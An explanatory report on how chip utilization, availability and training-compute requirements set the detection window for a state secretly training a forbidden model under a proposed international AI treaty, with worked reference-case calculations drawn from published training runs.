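# Best-case or typical chip utilization when setting detection windows for AI treaties

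## What a detection window is and how utilization changes it

An AI training treaty would be an international agreement under which states promise not to train AI models above an agreed size, or to do so only with permission. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have proposed fairly detailed designs, many of which limit the computation used to train a model. States that sign would want to check on one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, typically by detecting violations. The party checking is the verifier, and a party that secretly trains a forbidden model is the cheater. The detection window is the time from the start of the cheater's training run to its completion, and any action the verifier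 takes against the run has to happen within it.

The length of the detection window depends partly on how close a cheater can get to its chips' rated speed, the maximum listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Large training runs get well under that speed. A verifier can base the window on the speed that real runs reach or on the best speed the cheater could plausibly reach, which gives a shorter window.

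### Why a large run takes weeks or months

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps using a very large amount of data. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the chips have to stay in sync and exchange results constantly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, connected by fast links, performing thousands or millions of these steps over weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, similarly defines large-scale use of computing power as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

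Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a large database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb that training a model takes six FLOP per parameter per training example. The six consists of two operations per connection when the data passes forward through the network and four when the corrections pass back. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) needs 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI computing, would need about 3,200 years to do that much work at its full rated speed.

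So developers use many chips at once, and training still takes months. Epoch AI lists training durations of 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Bigger projects have mostly bought more chips rather than training for longer, so these durations are within eleven days of each other even though the computation used differs by a factor of more than 16.

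Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish sooner. A cheater could have reason to train for longer than that. If a treaty also slows progress in chips and algorithms, there is less to gain from waiting, and a cheater with a small hidden stock of chips may keep a run going past nine months.

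### Why completion is the deadline

Shavit points out that once a forbidden training run has produced its weights (the final values of the model's parameters), others can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Before the run finishes, the verifier can stop it by finding a building full of chips and switching them off, which is much easier than tracking down copies of a file afterwards.

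Detecting a training run before it finishes may still be too late. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning signs before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage, and a model that is 90% trained might already be useful. On the other hand, a verifier may find the hidden data center before training starts, while the cheater is still installing the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses the broader term "breakout time" for the period from when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence to when it succeeds. The detection window covers only the training run within that period, which is the part a formula can estimate.

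### The duration formula

The length of a run is the work to be done divided by the rate of doing it:

T = C / (N × P × U × A)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the run, which is the detection window | Seconds (86,400 to a day) | To be calculated |
| C | Computation the forbidden model requires | FLOP | 10^26 |
| N | Chips working on the run | Number of chips | 20,000 |
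| P | Peak throughput, the rated speed of one chip | FLOP per second | 989 trillion |
| U | Utilization | Share of peak | 100% or 40% |
| A | Availability | Share of calendar time | 100% or 90% |

Epoch AI uses the same relation to estimate the computation behind old models, multiplying chip-days, peak speed, utilization and the number of seconds in a day. An early OpenAI image model took roughly 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 30%. A verifier instead starts with the computation, C, and solves for the time.

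Peak throughput is easy to get wrong by a factor of two, even though the manufacturer publishes it. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, in which two of every four numbers in a block are zero and the chip skips them. Training a large model ordinarily doesn't benefit from sparsity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) therefore halves NVIDIA's figure to 989 trillion. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA, also give 989 trillion as the chip's ordinary ("dense") 16-bit speed in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. A verifier who copied the larger number by accident would halve every detection window. The same chip's peak also doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser, so a peak figure is not usable without its number format.

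Utilization, in full model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of that peak used for the model's own arithmetic. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the model FLOP per second that a run achieves, divided by the combined peak of all its chips. An engineer can measure it by multiplying the number of tokens the run processes each second by the FLOP that one token requires, then dividing by the peak for the number format in use, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) sets out. MFU includes only necessary work. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, which keeps the chips busy but brings the model no closer to finished, so neither MFU nor C includes the extra operations.

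No real run reaches 100% utilization, because chips wait for data from memory and for messages from other chips. They also slow down. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the rated peak assumes the highest clock speed, but the chip's power and heat management keeps changing the clock speed, sometimes by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%, so the 40% in the reference case is in the middle of the range.

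Availability is the share of calendar time in which the run makes lasting progress. When chips fail, the run stops, engineers restart it from the last saved copy, and the work done since that copy is lost. Utilization and availability need separate entries because they have separate causes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between utilization, which describes how well the model executes, and delivered throughput, which also depends on the warm-up after restarts and the supply of training data. However, a utilization figure can already include restart warm-up. In Beam's pretraining run, utilization was 21% in steady operation but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the average included the slow steps after each restart. Using 18% for U and then subtracting restart warm-up under A would count the warm-up twice.

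### The reference case

Suppose a cheater has 20,000 hidden H100s and wants to train a forbidden model that needs 10^26 FLOP. That model would be large but not extreme. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that its successor, Grok 4, used about five times that amount.

At full rated speed, the 20,000 chips together perform 1.978 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 5.06 million seconds, or 58.5 days. At 40% utilization, the same run takes 146 days. If it also makes progress only 90% of the time, it takes 163 days.

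The cheater has the same hardware and the same goal in both the 58.5-day and 146-day cases. The cases differ only in the assumption about how efficiently the cheater can run a secret computer cluster.

Because U is in the denominator, the window changes more when U falls than when it rises by the same amount. Moving from 40% to 50% shortens the window by 29 days, while moving from 40% to 30% lengthens it by 49. The number of chips is also in the denominator, and it varies far more. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the same combined peak performance as that many H100s. A site of that size could finish the reference run in about four days at 40% utilization and in under two at 100%. No inspection schedule can work with a four-day window, so the verifier has to monitor the chips at such sites continuously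 or keep them switched off. The choice between a 58.5-day and a 146-day window matters for the chips that the cheater has managed to hide.

The formula also treats N as constant. A cheater who keeps smuggling in chips during the run will finish sooner than the initial chip count implies. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips midway with some engineering effort.

### The condition a verification scheme must meet

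A scheme works against a given run only if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond ≤ T

Time to detect runs from the first day of training to the first solid sign that something is wrong. If inspectors come at fixed intervals and the cheater starts the day after a visit, detection can take as long as the whole interval. Confirmation is turning a suspicious heat signature or an insider's tip into a finding that governments will act on. Response is whatever stops the run. It is probably the hardest of these times to estimate, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement measures, does not address what should trigger a response to a detected violation.

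Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar subtraction in an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival powers. Gan's "response window" is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. For one of the two countries, it equals the time the rival needs to catch up minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In Gan's illustrative numbers, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, and the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. In the duration formula, this corresponds to T shrinking as N grows.

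Subtracting the time needed for confirmation and response also magnifies the effect of the utilization assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps together take 45 days. The verifier then has 101 days to notice the run at 40% utilization, but only 13.5 days at 100%. The higher utilization shortens the whole window by a factor of 2.5 and the time for detection by a factor of 7.5, because confirmation and response still take 45 days. Inspections every two months would therefore be frequent enough at 40% utilization but much too infrequent at 100%.

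### Whose best case

An assumption of 100% utilization can be called either "optimistic" or "conservative". An engineer who calls it "optimistic" means that it would be good to achieve. That is true for the cheater, who finishes in 58.5 days, but it is bad for the verifier. Shavit makes the same assumption, that training spreads perfectly over all the chips and uses every FLOP they offer, and introduces it with the word "conservatively". That word is also accurate, because a verifier who plans for full utilization is being careful. A reader who sees only one of these words therefore cannot tell whether the estimate errs high or low.

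"Best case" here means best for the cheater. Best-case throughput is the highest utilization and availability that the cheater could plausibly reach, and it gives the shortest window. It need not be 100%, which no real run attains. Typical throughput is what large runs have usually achieved, and it gives a longer window. A stacked best case is an estimate that sets every uncertain input, including C and N, to the extreme that most favours the cheater. The planning value is the single window length that the verifier uses to schedule its inspections and responses, and it can fall anywhere in the range.

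### Fixed chips or fixed time

Published work uses the formula in two ways, and both depend on utilization. A verifier who has estimated how many chips could be hidden can calculate how long the run would take. The verifier can also start from a fixed period, such as the interval between inspections, and calculate how many chips a cheater would need to finish the run within it.

| Assumption about the cheater | Days needed with 20,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
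|---|---|---|
| 100% utilization, 100% availability | 58.5 | 13,000 |
| 40% utilization, 100% availability | 146 | 32,500 |
| 40% utilization, 90% availability | 163 | 36,100 |

Shavit fixes the training time and calculates the number of chips. For a projected model of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above the reference case, he finds that a cheater would need about 4,030 H100s to finish within a year, assuming the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the cheater would need about 10,000. Inspectors in his scheme check a random sample of chips, so they must sample more to be likely to find one from a forbidden run if the run uses 4,030 chips than if it uses 10,000.

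When the time window is fixed, the danger in assuming typical throughput is that the verifier sets its chip threshold too high, not that it inspects too late. If it searches for hoards of 32,500 chips or more, a competent cheater with 15,000 falls below that threshold.

A third group of proposals bounds chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by time. Scher and Thiergart describe data centers that keep a record of what their chips have done, let the verifier check it, and then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Training the reference model takes 28 million H100-hours at full speed and 70 million at 40% utilization. A state with 30 million hours unaccounted for would seem to have too few to train the model at the typical 40%, but it would have enough if it ran its chips at full speed, the limiting case for a cheater.

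## What throughput large training runs achieve

Engineers who train large models openly have published utilization and availability for some runs. Most of the large runs reach 30–55% of their chips' 16-bit peak and make lasting progress 90–97% of the time. In the reference case (20,000 H100s and 10^26 FLOP), those ranges give windows of about 110 to 217 days, compared with 58.5 days at full rated speed.

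### From the rated peak to real runs

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, but even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of an H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an engineering handbook that puts the highest achievable speed at 794.5 trillion, or 80% of the peak. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a lower benchmark result of 700–750 trillion. Different software or matrix shapes could explain the difference between the two results.

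The reference run takes 73 days at 80% of peak throughput. A cheater training in 16-bit arithmetic could hardly shorten that time with faster networking or better staff, because the limit is inside each chip.

Small runs can come fairly close to this ceiling. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports 70.5% utilization for a model with 13 billion parameters on 64 chips, and 59.6% for one with 65 billion. But 64 H100s at 70.5% would take 71 years to complete the reference run, so these figures are weak evidence of the utilization a cheater could achieve when coordinating the thousands of chips needed.

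For runs on more than 10,000 chips, the highest figure comes from *MegaScale* (2024), which describes the training system of the Chinese company ByteDance. The system reached 55.2% utilization on 12,288 Nvidia chips of the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100's. A cheater with H100s would find 55% harder to reach, because an H100 spends relatively more time waiting for data. According to Blablová and Rahman's table of specifications, it does 16-bit arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the main Ampere chip for data centers, but its memory is only 2.2 times as fast and its links to other chips only 1.5 times as fast.

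Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the closest match to the reference case, since Meta trained it on nearly as many H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% utilization on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Utilization was 38% in a later stage, when the model trained on very long texts. These figures are still standard. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of AI infrastructure, uses the Llama range as its check for large training runs and sets its efficiency parameter to 42%.

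Huawei's two published results for its Ascend chips differ widely. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports over 52% utilization on 8,192 chips for a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% on about 6,000 chips for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized blocks. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a similar 28–32% for ByteDance's mixture-of-experts system. Beam, the 2026 run, was lower still, at 21% in steady operation. A cheater may still prefer a mixture-of-experts model, because using only a fraction of the parameters on each token reduces the computation needed.

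O'Brien and colleagues report 56% utilization for their runs, which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 128 H100s, but that figure probably includes repeated work that MFU should exclude. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training on their 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They report 15,632 chip-hours per run, which implies only 41% utilization, or 44% when counting some arithmetic that the rule leaves out. Their settings suggest that the software was recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which raises the work from six FLOP to eight. Six-eighths of 56% is 42%, which is close to the utilization implied by the chip-hours. A verifier who used the 56% figure would calculate a window of 104 days instead of 139.

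| Run | Year | Chips | Number format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MegaScale*, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 Nvidia Ampere | 16-bit | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 38–41% |
| *Pangu Ultra*, 135 billion parameters | 2025 | 8,192 Huawei Ascend | 16-bit | 52% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, 718 billion parameters | 2025 | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | 16-bit | 30% |
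| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 2025 | 128 Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | About 42% (reported as 56%) |

The runs from 2024 and earlier show what a competent team could do with the chips and software of the time, and a cheater starting today would have newer software.

A verifier can arrange this evidence as a ladder and see what each rung does to the window:

| Assumption about U | Share of 16-bit peak | Reference run | Evidence |
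|---|---|---|---|
| Rated peak | 100% | 58.5 days | Nvidia's data sheet |
| Ceiling for matrix multiplication | 71–80% | 73–83 days | O'Brien and colleagues; Blablová and Rahman |
| Best large runs | 52–55% | 106–113 days | *MegaScale*; *Pangu Ultra* |
| Typical large runs | 30–43% | 136–195 days | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*; *Pangu Ultra MoE* |

The days in the table assume 100% availability. The largest drop in throughput from one level to the next is between the matrix-multiplication ceiling and the best large runs, mostly because thousands of chips have to work together.

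### Why utilization falls

*MegaScale* identifies communication between chips as the major bottleneck in training large models. ByteDance's engineers reduced the time chips spent waiting by sending data while the chips were still computing, which raised utilization by 6.2 percentage points in a test on 256 chips. Mixture-of-experts models require more communication because the expert block that a token needs may be on a different chip.

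*Idle pipeline stages.* A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide its layers into stages and give each stage to a different group of chips, rather like an assembly line. They also cut each batch of training data into small pieces, called micro-batches, and feed them through one after another. At the start of every step, the later stages have nothing to work on yet. *Pangu Ultra* gives the idle share of time as

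(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

where p is the number of stages and n the number of micro-batches. Huawei's run had eight stages and 16 micro-batches, so the chips would have been idle for 7/23 of the time, about 30%. The engineers then gave each group of chips six thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. That has the same effect on the formula as using 96 micro-batches, and the idle share fell to 7/103, or 6.8%.

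The formula also shows why adding chips lowers utilization. Developers use extra chips to run more copies of the model side by side. If the batch stays the same size, each copy gets fewer micro-batches and spends more of its time idle. *MegaScale-MoE* gives this explanation for a fall in utilization from 32.5% to 27.9%. A larger batch would reduce the idle time, but beyond a certain batch size, the model learns less per token.

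A cheater who doubles the number of chips doesn't quite halve the time a training run takes. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, the speed per chip dropped from 430 trillion FLOP per second to 400 trillion, so the whole cluster became 1.86 times as fast.

A chip's memory has to hold the model, intermediate results, and the running averages that guide each adjustment to the model. When the memory fills up, engineers have to use smaller batches or recompute results instead of storing them, and both slow the run. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale example from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Enlarging a model from 120 million to 350 million parameters reduced the number of samples that fit on a chip at once from 184 to 20, and training became less efficient.

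Interrante-Grant and colleagues also had trouble getting data to the chips fast enough, so at first a chip would repeatedly work briefly and then drop to 0% utilization. They raised what they call GPU utilization to nearly 100% by loading data in parallel. But that number measures only how much of the time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still have an MFU of 40%, so a verifier shouldn't use a busy-time figure in the duration formula.

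After initial training, developers now often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, and it writes them one token at a time. *Pangu Ultra MoE* notes that computing speed tends to limit training, while memory access tends to limit text generation.

To generate one token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory, at two bytes each, and performs about two operations with each parameter, or about one operation per byte. An H100 could do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so a chip working on a single attempt would use roughly 0.3% of its peak throughput. Generating hundreds of attempts together makes utilization much higher, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. However, each attempt takes up additional memory, and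 chips may sit partly idle while the longest attempts finish.

Even a modest amount of generation can lengthen a run considerably. Suppose a tenth of the run's FLOP go into generation at 10% utilization and the rest into ordinary training at 40%. Generation then takes almost a third of the time, and overall utilization is 31%. A verifier therefore needs to know how much of the forbidden model's 10^26 FLOP, if any, is reinforcement learning.

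### The number-format trap

All the utilization figures in the tables above are shares of a 16-bit peak. Multiplying one of them by an H100's 8-bit peak, which is double the 16-bit peak, gives a throughput that is far too high.

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) make this mistake in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*. They estimate how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much compute as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. They use the 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100, but an 8-bit peak of 2,000 trillion for the H100, and multiply both by 55.2% utilization. That utilization is ambitious but possible for the A100, since *MegaScale* reports the same figure for Ampere chips. For the H100, it gives 1,104 trillion FLOP per second, more than the chip's 16-bit peak and about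 2.8 times the speed Meta got from each chip in its 16,384-chip run.

The paper's formula then gives about 350 H100s for a 90-day run. (The paper lists that number under the 150-day scenario, for which the formula gives 210.) With the 16-bit peak and 40% utilization, a 90-day run needs about 975. The error would lead a country planning a budget to underestimate the project's cost. A verifier who made it would think a cheater needed only about a third of the chips actually required, or would set the detection window at about a third of its proper length.

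8-bit arithmetic speeds up training by less than a factor of two because it shortens only the time that chips spend calculating. If a run averages 40% of the 16-bit peak and reaches 80% of that peak while multiplying matrices, its chips spend half their time on matrix multiplication. If 8-bit arithmetic halves that time and changes nothing else, the run takes three-quarters as long.

| Method | Reference run |
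|---|---|
| 16-bit training at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 146 days |
| 8-bit training, with only matrix multiplication sped up | 110 days |
| Mistaken: 40% of the 8-bit peak | 73 days |

The 110-day run's speed amounts to 27% utilization measured against the 8-bit peak and 53% against the 16-bit peak. The actual time savings from 8-bit arithmetic could be larger, because 8-bit numbers also take less time to move, or smaller, because engineers usually keep some sensitive calculations in a higher-precision format. Newer chips that offer 4-bit arithmetic further widen the gap between the advertised peak and the achieved speed.

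The safest approach is to use the speed a chip actually achieves, which is its peak speed times its utilization (P × U). Meta's H100s achieved 380–430 trillion FLOP per second, and that figure is the same whichever number format's peak is used to calculate utilization.

8-bit training could also improve the cheater's best case. A team that could reach 55% of the peak in 16-bit and then switched to 8-bit on the same assumptions would get 84% of the 16-bit peak, more than the ceiling for 16-bit matrix multiplication. It would finish the reference run in 70 days. Assuming that a team could do both is very demanding, because neither is easy on 20,000 H100s. But since 8-bit training is possible, the 16-bit peak is not a physical limit on what the cheater can do.

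### How often a large run breaks down

Availability depends first on how often something fails, since one broken chip can stop the whole run. If each chip, along with its share of the server and network, fails at a steady rate, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures.

Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 405B provides a rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one for about every 50,000 chip-hours. Some 78% of them had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, and faulty chips and chip memory accounted for the largest share. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for maintenance or changes to the run. (A figure of one failure every 2.78 hours, which also circulates, is what one gets by dividing the 54 days by all 466.)

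At the same rate, a cheater with 20,000 H100s would have a failure every 2.5 hours. The chance of a whole day without one is less than 1 in 10,000. A run of 146 days would stop about 1,400 times.

Failure rates vary a good deal between clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. One cluster had a failure about every 30,000 chip-hours and the other every 82,000, so Llama's rate was in between. At these rates, 20,000 chips would have a failure every 1.5 or 4.1 hours. The paper also confirmed that, in jobs of up to about 4,000 chips, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips. From this it projects a failure every 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips and every 14 minutes for 131,072.

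### Checkpoints and the Young-Daly rule

A run that fails every 2.5 hours would never finish without saved copies, called checkpoints. Engineers have to decide how often to make them.

Saving too rarely wastes work, because each failure costs half an interval on average. Saving too often also wastes time if training pauses for each save. If a save takes δ, the interval is τ, and the average time between failures is M, the share of time lost to both is roughly

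δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

τ = √(2 × δ × M)

In the reference case, M is about 2.5 hours (9,120 seconds). If a save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 9,120), which is 740 seconds, or a little over 12 minutes. Saving then takes about 4% of the time, and redoing lost work takes another 4%. If a restart takes five minutes, restarts take a further 3.3% (300 seconds out of every 9,120).

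Kokolis and colleagues combine the three costs in a formula for the share of productive time. For a job that doesn't have to queue for chips, with R as the restart time, it is

A ≈ (1 − (R + τ/2)/M) / (1 + δ/τ)

This gives 89% for the reference case. With the same save and restart times, it gives 90% for Llama's 16,384 chips, close to the availability of over 90% that Meta reports.

The result depends heavily on how good the cheater's engineers are at saving and restarting:

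| Time to save | Time to restart | Availability, 20,000 H100s | Reference run at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.5 minutes | 97% | 151 days |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 89% | 164 days |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 74% | 198 days |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 66% | 222 days |

The slow times in the last two rows are realistic. Kokolis and colleagues give save times of about five minutes and restart times of 5–20 minutes on Meta's research clusters. The formula is only approximate when failures take up this much time, because it assumes that the restart and the lost work are short compared with the time between failures.

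A month of frequent failures could reduce throughput as much as slow checkpoints. On one of Meta's research clusters, the failure rate rose from about 2.5 per thousand server-days to 17.5 at its worst. At the higher rate, a 20,000-chip run would have a failure every 33 minutes, and availability would be about 70% even if saving a checkpoint took 30 seconds and restarting took five minutes.

### The availability that real runs report

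The highest published availability comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports up to 97% productive time for a three-month run on 9,600 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, using a system called ByteRobust. The run had fewer failures because it used fewer than half as many chips as the reference case. But the methods should also work at 20,000 chips, as the first row of the table suggests.

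ByteRobust gains most of its advantage by reducing the time lost to each failure. The system keeps spare machines switched on and tested, so a replacement is ready at once. It saves checkpoints through otherwise idle links, and in tests it could save after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead. When the cause of a failure is unclear, it removes a whole group of machines, often eight when only one or two are faulty, and engineers examine them later while the run continues.

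Hidden faults are harder to deal with than crashes. Sometimes a run hangs without an error message, and ordinary software detects the problem only after 30 or 60 minutes. About 10% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded on ByteDance's platform were hangs. If one failure in ten delayed the cheater by an extra half hour, availability would fall by about two percentage points. Occasionally a chip produces wrong numbers without crashing, and in one such case ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines.

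Wan and colleagues also found that utilization changes during a run. ByteDance started with simple code and kept improving it while the model trained. By the end, utilization was 1.25 times its lowest value for a dense model and 1.58 times for a mixture-of-experts model. A published utilization figure may describe the tuned state. A verifier who applies such a figure to the whole run will get a window that is somewhat too short, unless the cheater starts with already-tuned code.

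### What a hidden site would change

The companies behind these figures trained openly, so they could order parts and call the manufacturer for help. A cheater might be unable to do either, but may have some advantages over ordinary developers.

During Llama's 54 days of training, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions. At the same rate per chip, 20,000 chips would have about 490 such interruptions in 146 days. Not every interruption means a dead chip, but even if all of them did, the cheater would lose 2.4% of its chips by the end, which hardly matters. The loss could be much greater if nobody can repair the servers. H100s usually come eight to a server, so if every fault put a whole server out of use, the cheater would lose almost 3,900 chips, a fifth of the total. A cheater can avoid most of this loss by moving working chips between servers or by setting aside a few hundred spare servers,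 which then don't count toward N.

Vendor support matters more for some chips than for others. Nvidia's software is mature, well documented and familiar to many engineers, so a cheater with smuggled H100s might manage without Nvidia's help. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe Huawei's equivalent as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to major customers to keep their systems running. They also mention historically poor utilization in large clusters of Huawei chips. The 52% in *Pangu Ultra* is Huawei's own result on its own chips, so it is a reasonable best case for a cheater with Huawei's help and probably too high for one without it.

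Good engineers can get much higher utilization from the same chips. In Huawei's dense run, software work raised utilization from 43% to over 52%. In its mixture-of-experts run, utilization rose from 18.9% to 30.0%, although the number of chips also rose by half. On 12,288 Ampere chips, ByteDance's system achieved utilization 14 percentage points higher than Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source training framework. Skill also affects availability. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 chips that failed and restarted 35 times, as happens when a job keeps returning to a defective machine. Automatic health checks are meant to prevent this, but an inexperienced team might not have them.

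A state willing to break a treaty could probably assign some of its best engineers to the run, and much of what they would need is in the papers discussed here. They could also practise on smaller, permitted runs until the code works well. If the site trains only one model, its operators don't have to share the chips or wait in a queue, and they can choose a model that suits the hardware. Before choosing a design for its mixture-of-experts model, Huawei simulated about 10,000 configurations. Among the best eight, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

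*Power and cooling.* Heat affected even Meta's purpose-built data center, where the speed of training varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday warmth. A hidden building with improvised cooling could lose more. Large runs also cause sudden swings in power use, on the order of tens of megawatts in Meta's case, when all the chips stop or start together. A cheater would have to smooth these out to protect the power supply, and possibly also to avoid notice. (Hiding the site can cost throughput in other ways as well, for example if the cheater splits the chips between buildings.)

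Most of these conditions would make a hidden run slower than an open one. But the published utilization figures may understate what a hidden run could achieve. Interrante-Grant and colleagues point out that recent releases from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others reveal very little about how the companies trained their models. These companies' engineers may have passed 55% utilization on large clusters without disclosing it, and a cheater could hire some of them.

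## How much computation the forbidden model needs

The reference case sets C, the computation needed to train the forbidden model, at 10^26 FLOP. In a treaty, that number could be a legal limit on training computation or an estimate of the computation needed to train a model with some dangerous capability. A legal limit stays the same until the parties amend it. The computation needed for a dangerous capability is uncertain from the start, and it falls as researchers improve their methods and data.

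Suppose the treaty's limit and the computation needed for the forbidden model are both 10^26 FLOP when the treaty takes effect, and a year later the model needs only a third of that. The verifier still plans for 163 days, the reference window at 40% utilization and 90% availability. At that rate, a cheater with a hidden site finishes the dangerous model on day 54, after 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors find the site and switch it off on day 150, they are within the planned window but 96 days too late. The cheater didn't need to hide the site, because the treaty permits a run of that size.

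According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), as the dangerous training run comes to need less computation, the parties to a treaty that limits training size have to keep lowering the threshold for the data centers they monitor, and eventually the run fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, is under pressure to raise its thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, on current trends, more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so regulators will have to either deal with all of them or raise the threshold.

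Negotiators could leave a safety margin by setting the legal threshold well below the capability requirement, but the margin shrinks as the requirement falls. If the threshold starts at a tenth of the requirement and the requirement falls by a factor of three a year, the margin is gone in about two years. After that, the verifier has to base the detection window on the capability requirement, because it is the smaller number.

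### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. They estimate it by comparing how much computation older and newer models used to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given score at predicting the next word in standard texts halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate comes from fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters and amount of training data, to the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper adds terms to the formula that make each parameter and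 each piece of data count for more every year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long main run on general data, not the later training that turns the result into a useful assistant or problem solver.

This is still the standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2–6× a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month halving time.

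A newer estimate covers a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit from more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

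The weak point is k, which depends on only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a k of 4× a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Allowing for statistical error within each family, the range is 1–50×, where 1× means the requirement doesn't fall at all.

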